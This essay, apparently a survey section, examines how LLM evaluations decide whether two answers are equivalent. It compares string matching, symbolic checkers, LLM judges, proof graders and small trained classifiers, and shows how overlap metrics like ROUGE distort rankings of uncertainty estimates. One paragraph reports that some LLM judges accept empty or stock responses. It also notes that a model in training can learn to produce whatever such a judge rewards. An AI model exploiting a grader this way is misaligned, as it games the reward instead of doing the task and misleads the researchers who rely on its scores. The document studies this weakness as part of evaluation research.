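When both answers are single numbers, token F1 and Jaccard can only be 0 or 1, so they do the same job as exact string comparison. This works well for problems with whole-number answers, which usually have one standard form. Suppose string comparison accepts a share $r$ of the right answers and no wrong ones. Its AUC is then

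$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) gives an idea of $r$ for harder problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the measured accuracy of the Qwen3-8B base model was about 18 percentage points higher with a scorer that recognises symbolic equivalence than with string matching. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so string matching must have rejected at least 18% of the answers that the symbolic scorer accepted. With the symbolic verdicts as labels, the AUC of string matching was therefore at most 0.91. If the model's accuracy under symbolic scoring was 60%, the limit was 0.85.

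### How a symbolic checker reaches a verdict

A symbolic checker compares values instead of strings, so it can match a model's answer of 2√2 to a reference answer of √8. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, introduced a checker called Math-Verify in January 2025. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) reports that Hugging Face then used it to re-score all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard.

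The checker first has to find the final answer in the response. Many prompts tell the model to put it in a LaTeX box. The checker in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) takes the last box or, if there is none, looks for a phrase like "the final answer is". It doesn't fall back on the last number in the text, because a number in the working may happen to equal the reference, and a wrong answer would then be accepted. As a result, it rejects some right answers that lack a box. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the extraction method alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points.

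Next, the checker removes differences in notation. Math-Verify's documentation, as reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists units, malformed fractions and spacing among the things the checker normalises. But notation sometimes carries meaning. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an equivalent pair that rules can miss, along with 0.5π and 90° in geometry. A program that deletes the units would compare 3 with 180 and reject the first pair, but it would accept "3 minutes" in place of "3 hours".

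Math-Verify then parses the cleaned string into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Words often cause this step to fail. *TinyV* (2025) identified natural language in the response or the reference as the main reason rule-based checkers reject right answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) has an example in which the reference begins "The generating function is" and the candidate gives only the formula. The two formulas also use different letters, n and m, to number the factors of a product, which does not affect the value. In another example, −4ni did not match −4in, where the reference set the imaginary unit in upright type.

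The third example from Aggarwal and colleagues is a probability density that contains 1 + v² in the reference and v² + 1 in the candidate. They blame differences in layout, including the order of the terms. SymPy normally treats these two sums as identical, so the words "for u > 0" in the candidate are a more likely cause.

The last step is to compare the answers. If both are numbers, the checker computes their values and allows a small difference. Both √8 and 2√2 are about 2.828427, so they match. With the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in *Entropy Regularization*, 0.333333 matches 1/3 but 0.333 does not. A tolerance can also be too loose, for example in a counting problem, where 10,001 and 10,000 are different answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, as a relative tolerance of 0.01% would.

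To compare two expressions with variables, the checker subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result. For example, (x + 1)² − (x² + 2x + 1) simplifies to 0, so the two match. Some simplifications take extremely long, so *Entropy Regularization* stops each one after five seconds. No algorithm can decide equality for all expressions that combine functions such as sine, exponential and absolute value. Even a difference of 0 does not fully prove that two expressions are equivalent. SymPy simplifies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) − (x + 1) to 0, although the fraction is undefined at x = 1.

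### How often symbolic checkers are right

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on problems from four mathematical datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as right or wrong, and its κ with human labels on 1,000 examples was 0.93. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the more difficult Skywork-OR1 problems. If about half of the answers were right, these rates correspond to AUCs of about 0.93 and 0.89.

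The checkers missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote them, as token F1 did in the study by Bulian and colleagues. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. Gupta and Joshi report that the checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers to general science questions.

A symbolic checker's settings matter as much as the choice of method. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested four checker configurations on up to 31,266 pairs of expressions certified as equivalent. The least accurate configuration accepted 53.8% of the pairs and the most accurate accepted 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. But a checker that only cleans strings and one that also uses SymPy disagreed on 0.4% of the pairs that both judged, so the pairs evidently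 tested formatting more than algebra. A study that reports using a symbolic checker without specifying its configuration is therefore about as hard to reproduce as one that reports BLEU without its tokenisation.

For numbers, a well-configured checker is still a much better substitute for a judge than an overlap metric. Like an overlap metric, it runs without a language model, but it also recognises that 0.5 equals 1/2 and rarely accepts a wrong answer. The researcher only has to choose a tolerance that suits the problem.

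### LLM judges on final answers

*Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing symbolic comparison with an LLM judge. It presents cases where the symbolic checkers in two popular evaluation frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, fail, and reports clear improvements with the judge. In one case, the reference answer is I(0)e^(−t/RC), a formula for a decaying current, and the model answers I(t) = I₀e^(−t/RC). The symbolic checker rejects this answer because it is an equation, while the judge accepts it.

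Cases chosen because one method fails make the other look good. They cannot reveal how often the judge accepts wrong answers that the checker would have rejected. Gupta and Joshi report both kinds of error for one rule-based checker and one LLM judge on MATH-500, from which the AUCs follow:

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.95 |
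| LLM judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.75 |

This judge was clearly worse than the rules, but others do far better, including the small model that nearly matched a rule-based checker on MATH in the study by Chandak and colleagues. No single error rate describes all LLM judges, because their models and prompts vary too much.

The comparison also changes when the answers are more complex. Aggarwal and colleagues used problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, 100 in each direction, and two people labelled each one. The labellers agreed on 168 answers. Of these, o3 was right on 94% and Math-Verify on the other 6%, since the sample contained only disagreements.

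Many of Math-Verify's errors were false acceptances. People judged 93 of the 168 answers not equivalent, and o3 made only 10 errors in all, so Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. Its precision was near-perfect on the simpler answers of Huang and colleagues. The sample contains only disagreements, in proportions that the researchers fixed, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate for ordinary data. But it does show that a symbolic checker's verdict of "equivalent" is less trustworthy for a matrix or a piecewise function than for a number.

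Smaller judges are less useful on the hard cases. Huang and colleagues gave six general-purpose models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. The models accepted 49% to 59% of the correct ones on average, and 66% to 84% of the answers they accepted were correct. Adding such a judge after the rule-based check raised recall, the share of correct answers accepted, by about 3 percentage points overall.

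Several projects now work in this order. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) runs a SymPy check first and uses Claude Opus 5 only if the check fails or is inconclusive. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) sends a mathematical answer to the judge only if the reference is a verbal description that no program can match. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) uses a judge to review the answers that its checker marked incorrect, and prompts it to decide whether "a competent mathematician would accept the prediction". This arrangement is sensible for most expressions, but for complex objects the judge should also review the answers that the checker accepted, because otherwise errors like those 83 remain.

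Like overlap metrics, LLM judges can group sampled answers inconsistently. When Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare eight answers to each problem in pairs, it sometimes judged A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A equivalent to C. Checking for exact equality avoids this problem, but allowing a numerical tolerance may not, because several small differences can add up to a large one.

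Some LLM judges also accept responses that contain no answer. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave judges single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. This matters more for training than for an ordinary benchmark, because a model in training can learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. An overlap metric would give a lone colon a score of about 0, but a model trained on overlap scores could learn to repeat words that are likely to appear in the reference answer.

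### Solutions with working

Overlap metrics are even less suited to full solutions, because the final answer is a tiny part of the text. If two 60-token solutions differ only in the final number, their token F1 is 59/60, or 0.98, although their answers conflict. If no token repeats within a solution, their Jaccard similarity is 59/61, or 0.97. BLEU-4 is also 0.98, because changing the last token affects only one sequence of each length.

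Two correct solutions can meanwhile look quite different. These three all give the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100:

- A: "Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. Each of the 50 pairs adds up to 101, so the total is 5050."
- B: "The average of the numbers is 50.5, and there are 100 of them, so multiplying gives 5050."
- C: "Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. Each of the 50 pairs adds up to 100, so the total is 5000."

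Solutions A and B are correct, and C is wrong. With punctuation and capitals ignored, token F1 is 0.39 between A and B and 0.92 between A and C. Six of the eight words that A and B share are common words such as "the" and "so". This pattern is likely to be common when one model writes several solutions with the same method and makes a mistake in one of them, but how often it occurs in real solutions is an open question.

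Extracting and comparing the final results is enough if only they matter, since 5050 matches 5050 and not 5000. It doesn't show whether the reasoning is valid, because a solution can reach the right number through two errors that cancel.

Some LLM judges also depend on familiar wording. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes "template sensitivity", where a judge grades standard worked solutions accurately but rejects a valid solution in an unfamiliar form. It tests GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning on solutions to equations of the form ax + b = cx + d. These equations are simple, so the difficulty of the mathematics is unlikely to explain the rejections.

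The choice of judge makes a large difference when there is no reference answer. In Tiwari's study, two small models rated 60 GPT-2 answers to mathematics questions. The Pearson correlation with the average human rating was 0.03 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B. Assuming the answers are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about −0.23 to 0.28 and 0.29 to 0.67, so the difference is probably real. Unreliable human ratings cannot explain it, because pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.97 across the whole study. LLaMA-3-8B reached 0.59 on factual questions, so a judge that works for facts may be useless for mathematics. However, the ratings measure the quality of a very weak model's answers, not whether two answers are equivalent.

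Judging without a reference answer is less reliable when the problems are harder or the models writing the responses are stronger. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong responses it accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing them got stronger.

### Proofs and mathematical statements

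A proof often has no final result to extract, so the grader has to check the process instead, as Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues point out in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. For *ProofBench*, their set of 435 model-written solutions to 145 problems, they used marking schemes that a language model drafted and experts verified. They found that graders give partial credit inconsistently without a clear scheme.

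LLM judges tend to be too generous with proofs. *QEDBench* compares seven of them with experts who spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs for 272 university-level problems. Many judges gave high scores to polished proofs with serious logical mistakes, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the solutions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the human score by at least two points. In 26 cases the scores differed over how serious an error was, and the judge often gave unearned partial credit. In 20 it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and in 18 it misjudged solutions with unusual formatting or skipped steps.

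Even single statements can be hard to compare. "Every vector space has a basis" is a theorem. Modules generalize vector spaces, and a vector space is a module over a field. "Every module over a field has a basis" therefore means the same as the original, whereas "Every module has a basis" is false. Token F1 with the original is 0.57 for the equivalent statement and 0.73 for the false one, because the words "over a field" make the statement true but also lengthen it, which lowers its score.

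Language models often make this mistake. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, restate theorems in the language of a more general field. In 60.6% of cases, the new statement covered more objects than the original. Some of these statements are still true and agree with the original wherever both apply, so a single equivalence score can miss the change. The researchers therefore had judges record truth, content and scope separately. The scope verdicts agreed well with an expert's (κ = 0.90).

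A proof checker can establish that a proof in a formal language such as Lean is valid, without an LLM judge. But it guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved, and that statement may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that are trivially true or impossible to prove. For proofs and explanations in ordinary language, the best automatic option is a strong LLM judge with a marking scheme and instructions to accept other valid methods. Because the judge is lenient, experts should still grade a sample, and neither an overlap score nor a symbolic comparison of the results can replace them.

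## What happens to research results when overlap replaces the judge

Researchers usually use an equivalence rule to study something else, such as which uncertainty estimate best predicts wrong answers or which model gives the most varied answers. A rule that misjudges a tenth of all pairs may leave their result unchanged or reverse it, depending on which pairs it misjudges.

Research on uncertainty estimates judges equivalence in two places. A marking rule compares the model's answer with a reference to decide whether it is right, and many of the estimates compare sampled answers with each other. Researchers have used overlap metrics for both, but the errors do far more damage in marking.

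### Errors shared by the marking rule and the estimate

The AUC of an uncertainty estimate is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) analyses how mistakes by the marking rule change the AUC.

Mistakes are harmless when they are unrelated to the estimate. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers among those marked right, and $b$ the share of right answers among those marked wrong. As with noisy judge labels, every estimate's margin above 0.5 is then multiplied by the same factor, $1-a-b$.

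The estimates therefore stay in the same order as long as $a+b$ is below 1. Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUC "unbiased" in this case, but their derivation shows that only the order is preserved.

The order can change if the marking rule and the estimate respond to the same irrelevant feature. Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each group are right. Length is then useless as an uncertainty score, with an AUC of 0.5. A second estimate ignores length and has a true AUC of 0.75. Now suppose a ROUGE threshold rejects 20 of the 25 long right answers because they are much longer than their references, and makes no other mistakes. It marks 30 answers right, of which 25 are short, and 70 wrong, of which 45 are long. Counting ties as half, the AUC of length becomes

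$$\frac{25}{30}\cdot\frac{45}{70} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{25}{30}\cdot\frac{25}{70} + \frac{5}{30}\cdot\frac{45}{70}\right) = 0.74.$$

For the second estimate, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 20/70, so its AUC falls to 0.68.

| Uncertainty score | AUC with correct labels | AUC with ROUGE labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Estimate unrelated to length | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The useless score now beats the useful one. More data would not help, because the error is systematic.

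Some real estimates depend on answer length by construction. A common one is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12, so the longer answer looks much less certain. Perplexity avoids this direct effect by averaging over tokens.

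Features other than length could also affect both the uncertainty estimate and the overlap score. Santilli and colleagues give the example of rare words, which could raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce its answer's overlap with the reference. An LLM judge can cause the same problem if the uncertainty estimate uses the same model, since both may then make the same mistakes. Santilli and colleagues expect this to matter less because judges make fewer mistakes.

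### Seven marking rules

To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty estimates on four models' answers to four sets of factual questions, changing only the rule for marking the answers. They compared seven rules: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, token F1, two embedding-based scores, a Qwen2.5-72B judge, and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether one text supports another. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, so even correct answers were often several times as long as the reference answers.

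The ranking of the estimates depended on the rule used to judge the answers. The baseline, answer length in tokens or characters, was competitive with the actual estimates under the overlap and embedding rules but came last under the LLM judge and AlignScore. Whole-answer probability, perplexity and classifiers trained on the model's internal states also moved considerably in the ranking.

Four people graded each of 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed with them best, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains all the reference's words in order. These three rules also ranked the estimates most similarly to one another, as one would expect if their errors were mostly unrelated to the estimates.

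ROUGE-L recall is the best of the simple rules here because extra words do not lower the score, but it still agreed less well with people than the judge did. Results with ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between question sets. Earlier papers had used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

### Detectors re-scored with a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* provides the numbers for a similar comparison. It marks the same answers once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini, then tests six detectors of wrong answers against both sets of labels. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy use token probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how widely the model's internal representations spread. The table gives average AUCs over three question sets, for models that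 saw no example answers:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
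| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting tokens beats every detector on both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is best on both.

Perplexity has the largest drop of any detector, with its AUC on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open falling from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers call this a drop of 45.9%, but they divided the difference by the lower figure. Divided by the original AUC, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage accounts for the AUC of 0.5 that a random score would get. Perplexity's lead over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

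eRank shows how the marking rule can mislead people who develop new methods. The researchers had adapted it as a detector themselves, and with ROUGE-L labels it reached an AUC of 0.925 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, the best of the six. With the judge's labels it got 0.678, and they now present it as a negative result.

Some AUCs rose instead. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, the AUC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.832 with the judge's, and that of perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789. Errors in the ROUGE-L labels would produce this pattern if they were unrelated to the detector's scores, because such errors pull a good detector's AUC towards 0.5.

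The detectors that lost most on average were generally those whose scores correlated most strongly with answer length. EigenScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank had 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy, which lost less on Mistral than every detector except length-normalised entropy, had correlations of 0.44 and 0.63.

Perplexity on Mistral has a reported correlation of −0.42 with length, so longer answers tended to have lower perplexity. Since ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong, one would expect an AUC below 0.5, but the reported value is 0.852. None of the AUCs in the paper is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers reversed a detector's direction whenever that raised its AUC. If they did so here, the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong had unusually low perplexity, and the 0.852 would not mean that perplexity worked as intended, even by ROUGE-L's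 labels.

Including example answers in the prompt made the marking rule matter much less for Llama. With five examples, no detector's average AUC changed by more than about 0.03 when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. Mistral followed the examples' format less closely, and perplexity's average AUC on its answers still fell from 0.777 to 0.635.

### Repeating an answer

*The Illusion of Progress* also tests the effect of length directly. The researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information, and measured the AUC again:

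| Question set | Original | One repetition | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The paper does not name the detector behind these figures. Perplexity is the most likely one, because its AUCs with ROUGE-L labels match the original values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA. But its AUC on SQuAD was 0.516, not the 0.842 reported here, so either 0.842 is a mistake or the test used a different detector or setting.

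Repetition can change the labels. If the reference is "1813", the answer "Written in 1813" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 2/4, or 0.5, and passes the threshold of 0.3. If the same answer is written twice, its F1 falls to 2/7, or 0.29, and it fails. A judge would probably accept both versions. Repetition also affects the detector, because a model assigns higher probability to text it has just produced. Both effects probably contribute to the rising AUCs, but the researchers don't report the judge-labelled AUCs for repeated answers that would separate them.

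### Length can be a real warning sign

A good detector can be related to length. Even with the judge's labels, answer length had an average AUC of 0.64 for both models in the table of detectors, because wrong answers tended to be longer.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, found a stronger effect in longer texts. They tested 46 uncertainty estimates on three models and four tasks. One task used answers based on supplied documents, and people had marked every unsupported passage in those answers. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with at least one such passage rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. The number of tokens in an answer predicted whether it had an unsupported passage with an AUC of 0.75, higher than any of the estimates.

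Length predicts errors partly because an answer counts as an error if it contains even one unsupported claim. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing one, an answer of 5 sentences has a 23% chance of at least one, and an answer of 20 sentences has a 64% chance. But length does not help to choose between two answers of similar length. Within each fifth of the answers by length, the AUC of the token count was close to chance.

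A marking rule should therefore not penalise length itself, but researchers should still compare every new estimate with a token count. If they test with ROUGE-L F1, they cannot tell how much of the token count's success is real.

Agnimo and colleagues also replaced their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with a Qwen model. The two models agreed closely on short answers. On long ones, Qwen found fewer errors but ranked the answers similarly, so the comparison of the estimates hardly changed. Choosing between two capable judges thus mattered much less here than choosing between a judge and ROUGE-L did in *The Illusion of Progress*.

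Better labels alone do not make the ranking of estimates reliable, because the ranking also depends on the model and dataset. Kendall's tau between the ROUGE-L and judge rankings of six estimates is 0.33 for Llama and 0.60 for Mistral, calculated from the average AUCs in *The Illusion of Progress*. Agnimo and colleagues found average taus of 0.30 to 0.71 when they changed the model but kept the dataset, and 0.09 to 0.13 when they changed the dataset but kept the model. The studies tested different estimates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that replacing the judge with ROUGE-L changes the ranking about as much as switching to another model, and less than switching to a dataset with another kind of task.

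### Comparing sampled answers by meaning or by words

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures a model's uncertainty by how much its answers to the same question differ in meaning. The method groups the sampled answers, typically ten, using the two-way entailment test, then computes the entropy of the groups' total probabilities.

If $p(c)$ is the total probability of group $c$, the result is

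$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c).$$

When a model's token probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group can take the place of $p(c)$.

In the original tests, the language model OPT answered each TriviaQA question ten times. The ten answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. Semantic entropy predicted its mistakes with an AUC of 0.83. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the AUC was 0.77.

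The cheap alternative skips the grouping and averages the overlap between all pairs of answers. With $M$ answers $s_1,\dots,s_M$, the average ROUGE-L is

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L}(s_i,s_j),$$

and a low value indicates uncertainty. Jaccard similarity can take the place of ROUGE-L. Lin and colleagues also use it in their eigenvalue formula for the number of meanings.

It is easy to construct cases where ROUGE-L scores conflicting answers higher than equivalent ones. The answers "23 episodes", "24 episodes" and "25 episodes" conflict, but their average ROUGE-L is 0.5. "It expands", "Its volume increases" and "Ice takes up more space" all describe the same effect of freezing water, but their average is 0.

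Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted mistakes better than the average ROUGE-L between sampled answers did. However, they counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. Unusual wording lowers both that score and the overlap between samples, so this rule may have favoured average ROUGE-L as a predictor. They report that the results held when they marked answers by exact match or ROUGE-1, but both of these also depend on wording.

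Lin and colleagues removed this problem in 2023 by having GPT-3.5 mark the answers, which a human check found to be about 95% accurate. They measured the accuracy of the remaining answers when a system discards its most uncertain ones first, averaged over every share it could discard. For LLaMA 2 on TriviaQA, this average was 76.2% when the system discarded answers at random, 91.7% when it estimated uncertainty with average ROUGE-L, and 93.1% when it applied the eigenvalue formula to an NLI model's entailment scores. Perfect knowledge of which questions the model tends to get right would give 96.5%.

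The next table shows how much of the NLI method's gain over random discarding average ROUGE-L kept, as calculated from their results:

| Answering model | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 80% | 84% | 98% |
| LLaMA 2 | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| OPT 13B | 77% | 90% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 76% | 86% |

The mean is 86%. Average ROUGE-L also did better in all 12 cases than counting the groups that the NLI model found. Lin and colleagues could compute full semantic entropy for three of the four models. Compared with that measure, average ROUGE-L did better in three cases, worse in five and equally well in one. How a method combines the similarities can therefore matter as much as whether it compares words or meanings. An average uses small differences in similarity that a yes-or-no grouping discards.

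The more recent tests, in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* and by Bouchard and colleagues, fit this pattern. Overlap preserved most of the LLM judge's advantage over chance on short answers and Python programs, but only about half on full-sentence answers.

The wider comparison by Agnimo and colleagues is less favourable to overlap. It includes estimates based on lexical overlap between sampled answers, but none is among the seven scores with the highest average AUC. Only one of those seven works solely by comparing the sampled texts, and it uses an NLI model to look for contradictions. The plain token count is also among the seven. Two of the four tasks involve long texts, where paraphrase is common.

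### When the cheap comparison loses little

Overlap between samples works best when the answers are short and the only aim is to rank questions by uncertainty. As with sampled programs, the ranking can be good even if many individual comparisons are wrong.

Applications that need the number of different meanings are less forgiving. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* shows that ten samples usually miss some of the meanings that a model would eventually produce, which makes semantic entropy too low. One correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If $n$ answers form $k$ groups, of which $f_1$ contain a single answer, the estimated total is

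$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

Suppose ten answers form groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1. The estimate is 4 × 10/8, or 5 meanings. If an overlap metric wrongly puts each of the five paraphrases in the largest group into its own group, there are 8 groups, 7 of them with a single answer, and the estimate rises to 8 × 10/3, or about 27. The correction magnifies the metric's errors because it adds more unseen meanings to the estimate when more answers are in groups of their own.

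The eigenvalue formula needs no such grouping. It was among the best uncertainty estimates in that study when it used an NLI model's entailment scores, and it did better than semantic entropy. The study did not test it with Jaccard similarity or ROUGE.

These results support using overlap to compare the sampled answers with each other and an LLM judge to mark the model's final answer. With ten sampled answers per question, comparing every pair takes 45 judgements, while marking the final answer takes one. Overlap can therefore replace nearly all the judge calls, with a modest loss on short answers. Using it to mark the final answer as well saves little more and can make the results of the whole test misleading. Using the same metric for both is especially risky, because unusual wording then makes an answer look both uncertain and wrong.

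### Measuring diversity

Studies of diversity also compare a model's answers with each other, but they report the amount of variation as their result. A measure that counts new wording as new content can therefore reverse a comparison between models.

For example, suppose two models each suggest a name for a cat three times. One answers "Luna", "How about Luna" and "I would go with Luna". The other answers "You could call it Luna", "You could call it Milo" and "You could call it Felix". The average token F1 between answers is 0.36 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. The first model therefore scores as far more diverse, although it suggested only one name and the second suggested three.

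*NoveltyBench* (2025) measures how many different answers models give to open-ended requests. It tested BLEU and ROUGE for deciding whether two answers were really different, found that the scores diverged from human judgement, and trained a classifier instead. Overlap is less reliable here than in uncertainty estimation because open-ended answers are often longer, and because models have habits of phrasing that affect all their answers, so the resulting errors do not cancel out over many prompts.

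Overlap is safer for comparing versions of the same model. Kuhn and colleagues used one minus the average ROUGE-L to track how the diversity of answers changed with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate, and semantic entropy worked best at an intermediate value of 0.5. When the model and questions stay the same, wording and meaning probably vary together, so the overlap score is likely to show correctly whether diversity rose or fell, though it cannot show how many different answers the model gave.

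## Small trained models and two-stage schemes

Small trained models and two-stage schemes are other cheap ways to grade answers. A classifier small enough to run on a laptop can take the question and both answers as input and learn from labelled examples which differences matter. A two-stage scheme can use an overlap score to grade the easy pairs and an LLM judge to grade the rest.

### A classifier with 210 million parameters

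*BERT-as-a-Judge* reports the largest test of a small classifier. The test covers answers from 36 models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 question sets: six multiple-choice, four on reading comprehension and five on mathematics. An LLM, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations to check these labels and agreed with 97.5% of them.

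The researchers then trained a 210-million-parameter encoder, a model that computes a score from a text instead of writing a reply, on about a million labelled examples. They compared it with the usual rule-based procedure, which prompts the model being tested to end its reply with its answer after "Final answer:". A program then extracts whatever follows that phrase and compares it with the reference. The comparison used exact match for multiple choice, ROUGE-L for reading comprehension and the symbolic checker Math-Verify for mathematics.

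The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the labels, averaged over the 36 models:

| Question set | Rules | Encoder, 210M | Qwen3 0.6B, trained on the same data | Gemma 3 12B, untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 75.6 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| SQuAD-v2 (reading) | 72.3 | 89.3 | 84.9 | 81.1 |
| CoQA (reading) | 67.0 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 77.0 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 92.5 |
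| MATH | 73.3 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 94.1 |
| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | 94.4 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.1 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 98.3 |

The encoder does far better than ROUGE-L on reading comprehension and about as well as a judge more than 50 times its size. Training matters a great deal at this scale. Without it, Qwen3 0.6B agreed with only 63% to 75% of the reading-comprehension labels, no better than ROUGE-L.

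The encoder beat Gemma on HotpotQA and SQuAD-v2, which supplied some of its training examples, but did worse than Gemma on CoQA and DROP, which supplied none. Part of the encoder's lead may therefore come from learning how Nemotron labels particular question sets. Such learning does not explain its lead over ROUGE-L, which is at least 11 points on all four sets. People disagreed with only about 3% of the reading-comprehension labels, so a method's agreement with people cannot differ from these figures by much more than 3 points.

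Access to the question explains only part of the encoder's advantage. Training it on the two answers alone lowered its agreement on reading comprehension from 89.2% to 84.2%, still far above the 73.0% for ROUGE-L. Its agreement on mathematics stayed at 93.9%.

The encoder takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor. Training took about 20 GPU hours, although two hours and a tenth of the examples were enough for multiple choice and mathematics. It can fail on particular kinds of response. On 60 problems from the AIME, a competition with whole-number answers, the encoder correctly graded only 57% to 70% of the responses from the three Ministral models.

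### Extraction failures and matching failures

The rules can fail at two points. The program may not find a final answer, or it may find one that the formula then wrongly rejects. *BERT-as-a-Judge* separates the effects of these failures on each model's measured accuracy, in percentage points, and gives the average change in the model's rank among the 36:

| Model and task | Change in accuracy | From extraction | From matching | Change in rank |
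|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B, reading | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 | down 1.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, reading | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | up 6.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, reading | −20.2 | 0.0 | −20.2 | up 7.0 |
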